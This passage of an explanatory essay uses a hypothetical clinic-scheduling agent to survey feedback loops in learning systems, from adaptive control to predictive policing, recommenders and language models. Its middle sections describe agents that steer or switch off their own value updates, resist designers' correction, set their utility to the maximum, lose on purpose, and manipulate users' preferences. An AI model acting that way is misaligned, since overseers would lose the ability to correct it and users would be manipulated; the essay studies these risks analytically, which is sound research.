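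The first run in the table failed for a different reason. At the frequency used in that run, the fast movements missing from the model delayed the system's response by half a cycle. Corrections therefore came too late and added to the error, much as outdated reports destabilise the MIT rule.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms they considered could be used with confidence in a practical design. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He accepts that practitioners had good reason to distrust the technology, but he treats the counterexample as one of several failures that can be explained and remedied.

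Part of the explanation is a lack of excitation, meaning that a constant target gives the controller little varied data, so even a tiny disturbance can dominate what it learns. Anderson and several co-authors showed in 1986 that persistently exciting signals pull the settings back quickly enough to withstand small effects that the model leaves out. In the same year, Narendra and Annaswamy proved that the settings stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. Engineers also modified the update rules, using methods called leakage, dead zones and projection, which a later section covers.

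Anderson also warns that a model learned under one controller is reliable only for a limited range of other controllers. The false waiting-list model, with a = 0.76 and b = 0.2, predicts perfectly when K = 0.3. If changing referrals then became free, the controller would calculate a new K of 0.76/0.2, or 3.8. On the real list, an excess of 10 patients would become a shortfall of 28 a week later and an excess of 78 the week after that. Similarly, a weight that has produced good outcomes under an agent's current policy could fail badly when the agent gets a new role or much more freedom to act.

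These controllers also have an independent target, which value weights lack. The director can set a target length for a waiting list and count the patients, but scoring the clinic agent's outcomes requires a judgment about how much urgency matters relative to waiting time. Measured outcomes can therefore correct w only if part of that judgment comes from outside the agent.

### One value for many different options

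Even with a good outcome measure, an agent can go wrong by using too few categories. In *Coarse Q-learning*, Jehiel and Satpathy (2026) study an agent that faces a changing menu of options and groups them into classes. Their example is a newcomer to Paris who judges wines by region and price range instead of remembering every bottle. The agent keeps one value for each class and usually picks the available class with the highest value. It then moves the chosen class's value towards the payoff it receives, in smaller steps as it gains experience with that class.

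If every option had its own class, an agent that strongly favours higher values would eventually learn to pick the best option on almost every menu. When a class contains several options, its value is an average over them, and the agent's choices determine how much each option counts in that average.

Suppose the clinic has one slot a day. On a quarter of days only urgent patients are available, on another quarter only long-waiting ones, and on the remaining half the agent has to choose. On days without a choice, the patient treated gains 4 units of health. On days with a choice, the cases are more serious. An urgent patient would gain 10 units and a long-waiting patient 12.

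If the agent rates urgent patients higher, it picks them every day it has a choice, and their average gain is (4 + 2 × 10)/3, or 8. It treats long-waiting patients only on days without a choice, so their average gain is 4. The outcomes support the ranking, although choosing long-waiting patients would do more good. If the agent starts with the opposite ranking, long-waiting patients average 9.3 and urgent patients 4, so the outcomes support that ranking too. Jehiel and Satpathy call this indeterminacy. It is a form of lock-in that persists despite measured outcomes and occasional exploration.

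Now suppose that patients gain 16 units on the days without a choice, and everything else stays the same. The agent also picks its higher-rated class on the days with a choice, when gains are smaller, and this lowers that class's average. If urgent patients come first, they average 12 and long-waiting patients 16, so the ranking reverses. If long-waiting patients come first, they average 13.3 and urgent patients 16, so it reverses again. From any starting point, the two values converge to about 13.7, but the agent still makes the worse choice, the urgent patient, on roughly 31% of the days with a choice.

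With three classes and payoffs between these extremes, the values may never settle. Jehiel and Satpathy give an example in which the agent cycles indefinitely through all possible rankings, even though the menus and payoffs follow the same probabilities throughout. Each change in the ranking changes which options count toward each average, and the new averages then change the ranking again. Unlike in the cycle of urgency, waiting time and benefit described earlier, the agent isn't comparing options inconsistently.

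The clinic agent's weight w is also coarse, since it applies one number to every kind of urgency. Separate weights for, say, pain and the risk of rapid decline would reduce this problem, but each weight would have fewer cases to learn from, and the agent would need more varied data to tell their effects apart.

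## Agents that foresee how their values will be updated

So far the clinic agent has picked whichever patient its current weights favour and let the retuning rule run afterwards. An agent that can predict the rule's effect may choose differently, because each decision also determines the weights it will use for the next one.

Suppose w is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. Tomorrow's weight will be 0.55 if urgency prevails today and 0.45 if waiting time does. In today's case, U = 0.50 and T = 0.48. Treating the urgent patient scores wU = 0.25 and treating the other patient scores (1 − w)T = 0.24, so urgency should narrowly prevail.

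Now suppose the agent knows which case it will face tomorrow. It might be a close case with U = 0.5 and T = 0.6, where a weight of 0.55 favours the urgent patient and a weight of 0.45 favours the other. Or it might be a single patient with a long wait (T = 0.8), who will get the slot whatever the weight is.

| Tomorrow | Weight that scores tomorrow | Total if urgency prevails today | Total if waiting time prevails today |
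|---|---|---|---|
| Close case | today's (0.5) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.54 |
| Single patient | today's (0.5) | 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 | 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64 |
| Single patient | tomorrow's (0.55 or 0.45) | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 | 0.24 + 0.44 = 0.68 |

If the close case comes tomorrow, the agent takes the worse option today so that it will still decide tomorrow as its present weights recommend. If the single patient comes tomorrow, the agent has no reason to do this when it scores tomorrow's outcome by today's weight. But when it scores that outcome by tomorrow's weight, it again takes the worse option today, because a lower w gives a higher score to a treatment it would provide anyway. Today's urgent patient then loses the slot with no benefit to tomorrow's patient.

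### When an agent preserves its goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that can rewrite their own utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. With each action, the agent also picks the utility function it will have at the next step. Its choice depends on how it scores the future.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every outcome the top score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the plan's total score is 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1, so it no longer needs to win.

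An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its current utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. It is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it may do so by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current function, but correctly predicts how its altered self would act. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original function, at least in the situations it reaches. It might rewrite itself to run faster, but not to pursue a new goal. Hibbard had earlier proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function.

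These results support Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals. The clinic agent would preserve its goals by switching off the retuning rule. With the close case ahead, a step size of zero would score 0.25 + 0.30, or 0.55, which is more than either option in the table. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, because an agent whose utility function changes as it learns will have an incentive to stop learning. It will also resist designers who try to correct a badly chosen function.

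Goal preservation would therefore end the drift, but it would fix the weight at whatever value the agent held when it gained control of its own retuning. If that happened after the five decisions in the first worked example, the weight would stay at 0.624.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A better design would give the agent no reason to steer its learning or to stop it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out what this requires of an agent that learns its reward function (its scoring formula) while trying to maximise it.

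A learning process takes the agent's whole history h of actions and observations and gives a probability to each candidate reward function R. Let e(h) be the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected result,

Σ P(h | π) e(h), summed over all histories,

is the same for every policy π the agent could follow, whatever has happened so far. Otherwise the process is riggable, and the agent can push its learning towards a reward function it finds easier to satisfy.

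A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that the environment μ alone fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments.

The agent's actions can then change what it knows about the environment, but not which reward function is right.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor goal. The classification of the child's learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

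| Belief about the parents | What the choice of parent changes | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | nothing | uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | sometimes the answer, but never the odds | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | the answer, with certainty | riggable |

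Independent answers make the process influenceable because the parents can disagree. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, banker is certainly right if the agent asks the mother and doctor is if it asks the father, so no fixed fact about that world can give both results.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is false, as the independent parents show, but Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history and so leads to the same optimal behaviour. This counterpart can look strange. With independent parents, it assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward to the world where both would say "banker", and half of each reward to the world where only the mother would.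 A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell these two worlds apart, and their assigned rewards average to the banker reward.

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to 10 − 1 = 9 points and the father's leads to only 1. Yet under either goal, the child would have scored 1 point more by asking the father. An agent that maximises its expected reward under an unriggable process never acts against all its possible goals in this way.

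The agent may also avoid learning which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid where each move loses 0.1 points. An agent that asks neither parent about its career treats banker and doctor as equally likely to be right. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It scored this as 4.9 points, but under the doctor goal it earned −0.1 and could have earned 0.9.

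Unriggable learning still permits some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can change its goal to a win for the opposing side. Either way, the chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half, so the process is unriggable. The program will make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

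### Whether learning from one's own choices can be uninfluenceable

The clinic agent's retuning rule is riggable for any step size above zero. Siding with urgency instead of waiting time leaves the next weight higher by s. After n decisions, always choosing one side or always choosing the other makes a difference of

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

which is 0.65 after ten decisions with a step size of 0.1. The expected weight therefore depends on the agent's policy, so the rule can't be uninfluenceable either.

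This holds even when f(w) = w and the weight stays constant on average. That average applies to an agent that follows its response function, but an unriggable process must give the same average under every policy, including one that picks patients for their effect on w.

When there is a right weight to discover, an agent's update process is uninfluenceable if it applies Bayes' rule to outside evidence about that weight and ignores the agent's own verdicts. If the agent's decisions instead determine which weight is right, any update rule that lets those decisions set the weight is influenceable.

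Armstrong and colleagues describe a fix that works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent adopts the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. They give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever is written in an envelope an hour from now, which can write the instruction itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to maximise what would have been written there had nobody switched it on.

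For the clinic, the default could be to decide each case by the current weights, without looking ahead. The agent would calculate the weight that an imagined copy following this default would reach with the same patients, and adopt that weight regardless of its own decisions. This removes the agent's reason to steer its future weight, but the copy's weight still drifts, just as the clinic agent's does without foresight.

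The fix also requires designers to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Which weights should judge the result

Suppose an agent's values will change whatever it does. Someone still has to decide which of its successive values should score its behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem for people whose preferences an AI system can influence. Their model adds a changeable "cognitive state" θ to the usual description of a decision problem. At each step the system takes an action a in a situation s, and the probabilities of what follows are

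P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be good by a person's present preferences and bad by their later ones. The clinic agent fits the model if θ stands for the agent's own weight w.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. The first showing scores −100 under Bob's original preferences, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Under his new preferences, each later showing scores +100. No policy is best under both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might use in such cases.

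| Objective | What scores each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | preferences at that step | rewards shifting people to preferences that score higher |
| Final reward | preferences at the end | ignores everyone the person was before |
| Initial reward | preferences at the start | blocks later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts | preferences the person would have had without the system | rules out improving on those preferences |
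| Constrained real-time | preferences at that step, but the system may not alter their course | may leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | preferences now, ignoring the future | still allows quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one set of preferences that the designer picks | the designer needs grounds for the pick |
| ParetoUD | all reachable preferences, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | often permits only inaction |

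Real-time reward resembles the hedonistic agent's scoring, and initial reward resembles the realistic agent's. Initial reward can cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under initial reward is to keep him one. If he recovers by chance, the system will try to convert him back. Relearning his preferences later may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

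Maximizing initial reward can also change a person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but will hate it once he is one. A system that optimizes for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his reward under his new preferences is −10 per step.

Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible preference change, real-time reward favours any change that raises the long-run average score, provided the horizon is long enough. Suppose every future patient at the clinic is a single patient with T = 0.8. Moving w permanently from 0.5 to 0.45 adds 0.04 to each score, so 25 cases would make up for a one-off loss of a full point. Short horizons can also create problems. Clickbait raises engagement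 now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not.

Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare the system with doing nothing, but the clinic agent can't do nothing, because someone must get the slot and either choice moves the weight. The director would have to choose a baseline, such as the weight human schedulers would have used, which is the judgment these objectives were meant to avoid. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective is right for every setting, though they note that people help one another acceptably without one.

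### The shard-theory reply

Some researchers think that ordinary learning is less dangerous to an agent's values than these models imply. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory to explain how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a value as a "shard", an influence on decisions that past rewards built up and particular situations activate. For instance, when a friend's smile feels rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend.

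On this view, a person's existing values also affect which experiences they seek out. *Broad Picture of Human Values* describes shards that weigh against plans likely to change them. Someone who loves their family won't choose to start hating them, because they would then make their family unhappy.

The theory implies that an agent can try new things without drifting far. Suppose the clinic agent once lets a relative's complaint decide a case, and the relative's thanks act as a reward. With a step size of 0.05, a new value, pleasing relatives, gets a weight of 0.05. But the agent has also learned that acting on the complaint delayed a sicker patient who had waited longer. Urgency and waiting time hold the other 0.95 of the weight, and both count against acting on such a complaint again. The new value is outweighed in every later case, and its weight soon fades.

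This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any rewarded experiment must change an agent's values. But it works only if the agent can predict the consequences and its established values agree with each other, and in the clinic's contested cases those values disagree by definition.

A veto can also fail to stop gradual change. Suppose U + T = 1 in every case and break-even weights are spread evenly. If the weight moves from w to w + δ, the agent decides differently in cases whose break-even weight b lies between w and w + δ. Each of these decisions loses b − w, judged by the old weight. Averaged over all cases, the loss is δ²/2.

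A shift of 0.05 therefore causes a loss of 0.00125 per case, and a shift of 0.30 causes a loss of 0.045, 36 times as much. If the larger shift happens in six steps of 0.05, an agent that checks each step against its current weights finds a trivial loss of 0.00125 each time. It may never object to the total shift, because after each step it judges by the new weight instead of the old one.

### When the veto protects an accident

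A stronger veto would stop this gradual movement, but it would also stop corrections. In the convergence example near the start, copy A had a weight of 0.71 after ten decisions and copy B had 0.38, and both later settled at 0.60 because of the mix of patients. Suppose each copy had learned to foresee its updates after the tenth decision. Copy A puts the urgent patient first when the break-even weight is 0.65, and it can predict that it would not do so at 0.60. By its current weights that is a mistake, so it has reason to block the change. Copy B has the same kind of reason to stay at 0.38.

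The veto would then lock in the weight each copy had converged to. Each copy would competently defend that weight, even though it came from ten chance decisions.

The weaker value may lose even more. According to *Broad Picture of Human Values*, a shard that others overrule too often will weaken and disappear. The retuning rule has the same effect on a value that keeps losing, so the veto protects whichever value is already stronger.

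A designer who wants the veto to protect good values therefore has to make sure the agent has those values before it gains the foresight to defend them. In Pólya's urn, the first few decisions largely settle the final weight, so an agent that gains foresight after a few weeks of work would mostly be protecting a weight set by chance.

An agent could avoid this if its goal were to use the right weight and it treated w as an estimate of it. In the grid experiment, an agent that believed the parents agreed had a goal of this kind. Going straight for the money was worth 4.9 points to it, but it expected 5.2 from asking the father first, so it asked. The clinic agent would welcome correction for the same reason if it could ask someone whose answer didn't depend on the agent's own past decisions.

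## Feedback loops in recommender systems and predictive policing

Outside information can correct an agent only if the agent's own choices don't control which information reaches it. In many deployed systems, earlier choices determine the data used to make later ones. A recommender learns what people like mainly from how they respond to the items it showed them, and a program that plans police patrols learns about crime partly from what officers find in the places it sent them.

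The clinic agent is in the same kind of loop, but its log contains only its own verdicts. Police records also contain some information about the district, because a patrol may or may not find a crime. People can also respond to these systems, since a recommendation may change what someone wants to watch and patrols may deter crime.

### Patrols that follow past discoveries

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) simulated how PredPol, a program that several US cities have used to plan patrols, would have handled drug crime in Oakland, California. PredPol adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the crime forecast for its area. Police records already showed 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than in other parts of the city, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could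 amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

When simulated patrols found additional crime in the areas PredPol had picked, the program recommended those areas even more strongly. Lum and Isaac had to estimate where drug crime really happened from public health data. However, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, points out that the loop doesn't depend on those estimates. Even if the data are representative at first, they stop being so once the program directs the patrols. The news site Motherboard reported that Oakland's police turned PredPol down, so the result remains a simulation.

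*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn model. A city has two regions, A and B, and one officer, who visits one region a day. The goal is for each region's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. The officer draws a ball to choose the region, puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour only after finding a crime there.

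If both regions have the same crime rate, this is Pólya's urn, except that on some days no ball is added, so the patrol shares settle at random values whose distribution depends on the starting balls. For example, Ensign and colleagues took starting counts of 609 and 379 from the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents. If the true crime rates in those regions were equal, the first would end up with about 62% of patrols, give or take 1.5 percentage points, and further patrols would never correct this.

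If the crime rates differ, one region eventually gets every patrol. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If B has a share w of the balls, the next new ball is B's with probability

0.11w / (0.11w + 0.10(1 − w))

This is larger than w whenever w is between 0 and 1, so B's share of the patrols tends to rise until it reaches 100%, even though B has about 52% of the crime.

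When the crime rates are this close, the takeover is slow. Without random variation, an urn that starts with 100 balls for each region has to grow to about 307,000 balls before B's share reaches two thirds. One officer making one visit a day would need nearly 8,000 years to reach that point. The takeover is much faster if the rates are further apart or if the program forgets old data.

Police also learn about crime from residents' reports, which come in from both regions wherever the officer goes. The next table gives the long-run patrol shares calculated from the formulas in Ensign and colleagues' paper, using their estimates of drug use as the true crime rates.

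| Regions compared | Incidents on record at the start | Correct share for the first region | Share if only discoveries count | Share if reports and discoveries count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most incidents and second most | 609 and 379 | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Most incidents and a random region | 609 and 7 | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

In simulations of 1,000 days, the urns that used only discoveries moved towards sending every patrol to the first region. Reports reduce the error to between three and five percentage points in these two cases, but Ensign and colleagues stress that reports can't remove it completely. The reduction assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

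### Correcting for how likely a discovery was

Ensign and colleagues' correction gives less influence to discoveries that the patrol plan made likely. Suppose regions A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and A gets 900 of 1,000 visits. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the other region's share of visits, so it keeps 10% of the discoveries in A and 90% of those in B, or about nine from each.

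Alternatively, the program can keep every discovery and divide each one by the probability of the visit that produced it. That gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use the same method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

With the correction, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is A's crime rate divided by the sum of the two rates, regardless of the current patrol shares. The response function in the slope test is therefore flat, so the urn converges to the correct shares.

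The correction can also work without access to a program's internals, because it only filters the data going in. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in year-long simulations. The patrol shares varied wildly from run to run without the filter, but fluctuated noisily around the correct values once it was applied.

However, the method needs some patrols in every region, because reweighting cannot supply data for a place officers never visit. It also assumes that the chance of finding a crime on a visit reflects the true crime rate. If officers search more aggressively in one region, the corrected data will still overstate crime there.

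The clinic agent couldn't use this correction to find the right weight. If it favors urgency with probability f, the filter keeps those decisions with probability 1 − f, so they enter the filtered log at a rate of f(1 − f). Decisions that favor waiting time enter at the same rate, (1 − f)f, so the log would always be split evenly, whatever the patients were like.

### Simulated recommenders

In the urn model of predictive policing, crime rates are fixed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) instead models users whose interests change in response to what they see. The more interested a user is in an item, the more likely they are to click on it. A click then moves their interest slightly in one direction, and not clicking moves it by the same amount in the other. The user in this model resembles the clinic agent.

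The researchers simulated 5,000 rounds in which a recommender showed a user five of 100 items. Four of the five recommenders they compared quickly narrowed to the same five items, and so did the user's strongest interests. The fifth, which picked items at random, also pushed interests to extremes, but more slowly.

A recommender that knew the user's exact interests and always showed the top five items drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them by experimenting. Continual random exploration helped, and so did steadily adding new items, because the user then saw each item less often. These results depend on the assumption that exposure keeps changing people's interests without limit. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests can't be observed directly, so researchers would need a good proxy to study the effect in real users.

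Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, showed that a feedback loop can narrow users' behaviour even if their tastes never change. They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. They compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, which match each user's true preferences.

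When a recommender trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then returned to it. When it retrained repeatedly on data that its own recommendations had influenced, the overlap kept growing, but users didn't get more value from what they chose. The users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap with others. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data, much as in the policing correction, reduced the overlap and gave users more value.

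Later simulations disagree about whether individual users' choices narrow. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues used Amazon shopping data and found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on a few popular products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) separated the effect of how much people rely on recommendations from the effect of time. When reliance was held constant, each person's choices became less varied over time with every recommender and dataset it tested. A study that compares heavy and light use of recommendations could therefore miss a decline that happens at both levels.

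### Experiments with real users

The largest recent experiment found that consumption was less concentrated with a better recommender. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender Netflix had at the start, and the other received each improvement as the company released it.

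The improvements reduced the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and of viewing by 1.2%, as measured by a standard index. Viewing shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half hardly gained. Total viewing time rose by 0.37%, so the added variety didn't make the recommendations less appealing.

The researchers, all Netflix employees, think this happens because recommenders have little data on less popular titles and fall back on popular ones when their predictions are uncertain. A better algorithm can learn more from the same data, so it falls back on popular titles less. An earlier Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), used a model of viewers' choices to estimate that returning to an older type of algorithm would reduce engagement and the diversity of viewing.

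These results are evidence against the claim that better recommenders must narrow what people watch. But both groups in the experiment used recommenders that learned from viewing data, so the experiment compared two feedback loops. It doesn't show how varied viewing would have been without a feedback loop, or what happens over several years.

Experiments on political content have also found small effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which nearly 9,000 participants used a purpose-built copy of the YouTube interface. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on participants' attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average (University of Pennsylvania, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*), so the experiments can't rule out a slower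 effect.

A 2024 study of YouTube found that users who followed its recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). The study also used automated accounts to test how long the recommender kept suggesting partisan videos after a user lost interest in them. The sidebar moved to moderate content after about 30 videos, while the homepage adjusted more slowly (The Brighter Side of News, *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds*). A recommender that adjusts this quickly is unlikely to lock in the effects of an early accident by itself.

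The clearest evidence of a lasting effect comes from an experiment on the social network X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The next table shows the effect of switching feeds on some outcomes, in percentage points, compared with users who kept the same type of feed.

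| Outcome | Switched to the algorithmic feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Turning the algorithm on had an effect that turning it off didn't reverse. One reason is that the algorithm promoted conservative content, which led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was off, so they continued to see their posts. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off detectably changed which party users identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

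This asymmetry could also explain why Facebook and Instagram users' attitudes didn't change when researchers replaced their algorithmic feeds in 2020, since the algorithm may already have had a lasting effect by then. On X, the list of accounts a user follows is a little like a decision history because it carries past choices into future feeds. But the direction of the shift came from what the algorithm promoted, and the X experiment doesn't show that small chance differences between users grew into large ones.

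### When repeated retraining settles

If people respond to a model's predictions, retraining the model changes its future training data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) showed when repeated retraining converges. In their example, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears when the model is in use. Each round of retraining chooses the settings that would have had the lowest average error on the latest data:

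next θ = the θ′ that minimises average error on D(θ)

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is a fixed point of retraining.

The convergence theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when θ changes by one unit. The curvature γ is the least amount by which the error function must curve upwards around its minimum. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the error function can change when the settings or the data change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any start if

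ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. As with a slope below 1 in the urn models, a change in one model has to produce a smaller change in the next.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions fails. Suppose a traffic app predicts that a road will be jammed, so drivers avoid it and it stays clear. The retrained app then predicts a clear road, which attracts enough drivers to jam it, and the predictions alternate forever. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

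A one-dimensional example, adapted from a biased coin in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, illustrates a stable point. Half of a streaming service's users are fans of crime dramas. With neutral recommendations, 70% of fans and 30% of other users would watch a new crime series. The recommender predicts a 0.5 + θ chance that a fan will watch it and a 0.5 − θ chance for other users, and it shows the series more prominently when its prediction is higher. This changes the real chances to 0.7 + 0.25θ for fans and 0.3 − 0.25θ for other users.

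Retraining matches the next prediction to the latest behaviour, so

next θ = 0.2 + 0.25θ

Starting from θ = 0, the prediction for fans rises from 50% to 70%, then 75%, 76.3% and 76.6%, and settles at 76.7%. The distance to the stable point shrinks by three quarters in each round.

| Recommender | Prediction for fans | Fans who actually watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
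| Stable point | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Lowest possible error | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

At the stable point, the predictions are exactly right, but partly because the recommender has changed what people do. Someone who checked only its accuracy might conclude that 76.7% of fans would choose the series even without the recommender. False estimates in adaptive control can similarly produce data that confirm them.

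The recommender could reduce its error below that of the stable point by overstating its predictions, because this would push fans towards the series and other users away from it, making both groups easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and lowest-error models are close together when predictions affect the data only weakly. But a low prediction error doesn't mean that users are better off. In this example, the model with the lowest error separates the two groups' viewing the most.

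### Loops between language models and their users

Language models learn from what people write, and people in turn learn from the models' output. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop could make a population confident in false beliefs that are then hard to change.

In their mathematical model, many people and one language model estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements, so without a loop everyone would eventually find the right answer. The language model combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to each person. People treat this report as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier views, so those views are double-counted, as in the clinic agent example, but here across a whole population.

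Let N be the total number of people and models, λ₁ the weight that the language model gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the model's. The group's beliefs converge to the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and have no chance of doing so if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. Confidence that people have merely recycled then grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate. Errors in the early measurements therefore dominate the result.

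Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's views less weight as a group grows, so the condition for lock-in may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge that don't depend on users could also weaken the loop.

The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and used the same model as an authority that summarised everyone's views. On four topics from a Reddit debating forum, opinions became less varied and ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulated people received no new evidence during the discussion, and the prompts presented the authority as an expert, so real users might respond differently.

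To look for the effect in real users, the team analysed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should start falling faster after each switch to a new version of the model trained on newer human data.

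| Test | Result on the main measure of diversity |
|---|---|
| Trend over time, GPT-4 | fell |
| Trend over time, GPT-3.5-turbo | rose |
| Change in trend at three version switches | turned downwards each time |
| Effect of the switches on individual frequent users | negative, but not significant (p = 0.07) |

The results for individual users were negative on all six measures the team tried, but only two were statistically significant. The opposite trends for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo also don't fit a simple pattern of steady narrowing. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference in moral and political topics.

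The changes at the version switches are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because most other influences on users would change gradually. But a new version can differ in style and ability as well as in its training data, and any of these could change what people ask about. Lower diversity is also a much weaker effect than lock-in, which would require beliefs to resist contrary evidence. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest a randomised experiment, for instance with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for some users.

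## Language models trained on their own answers

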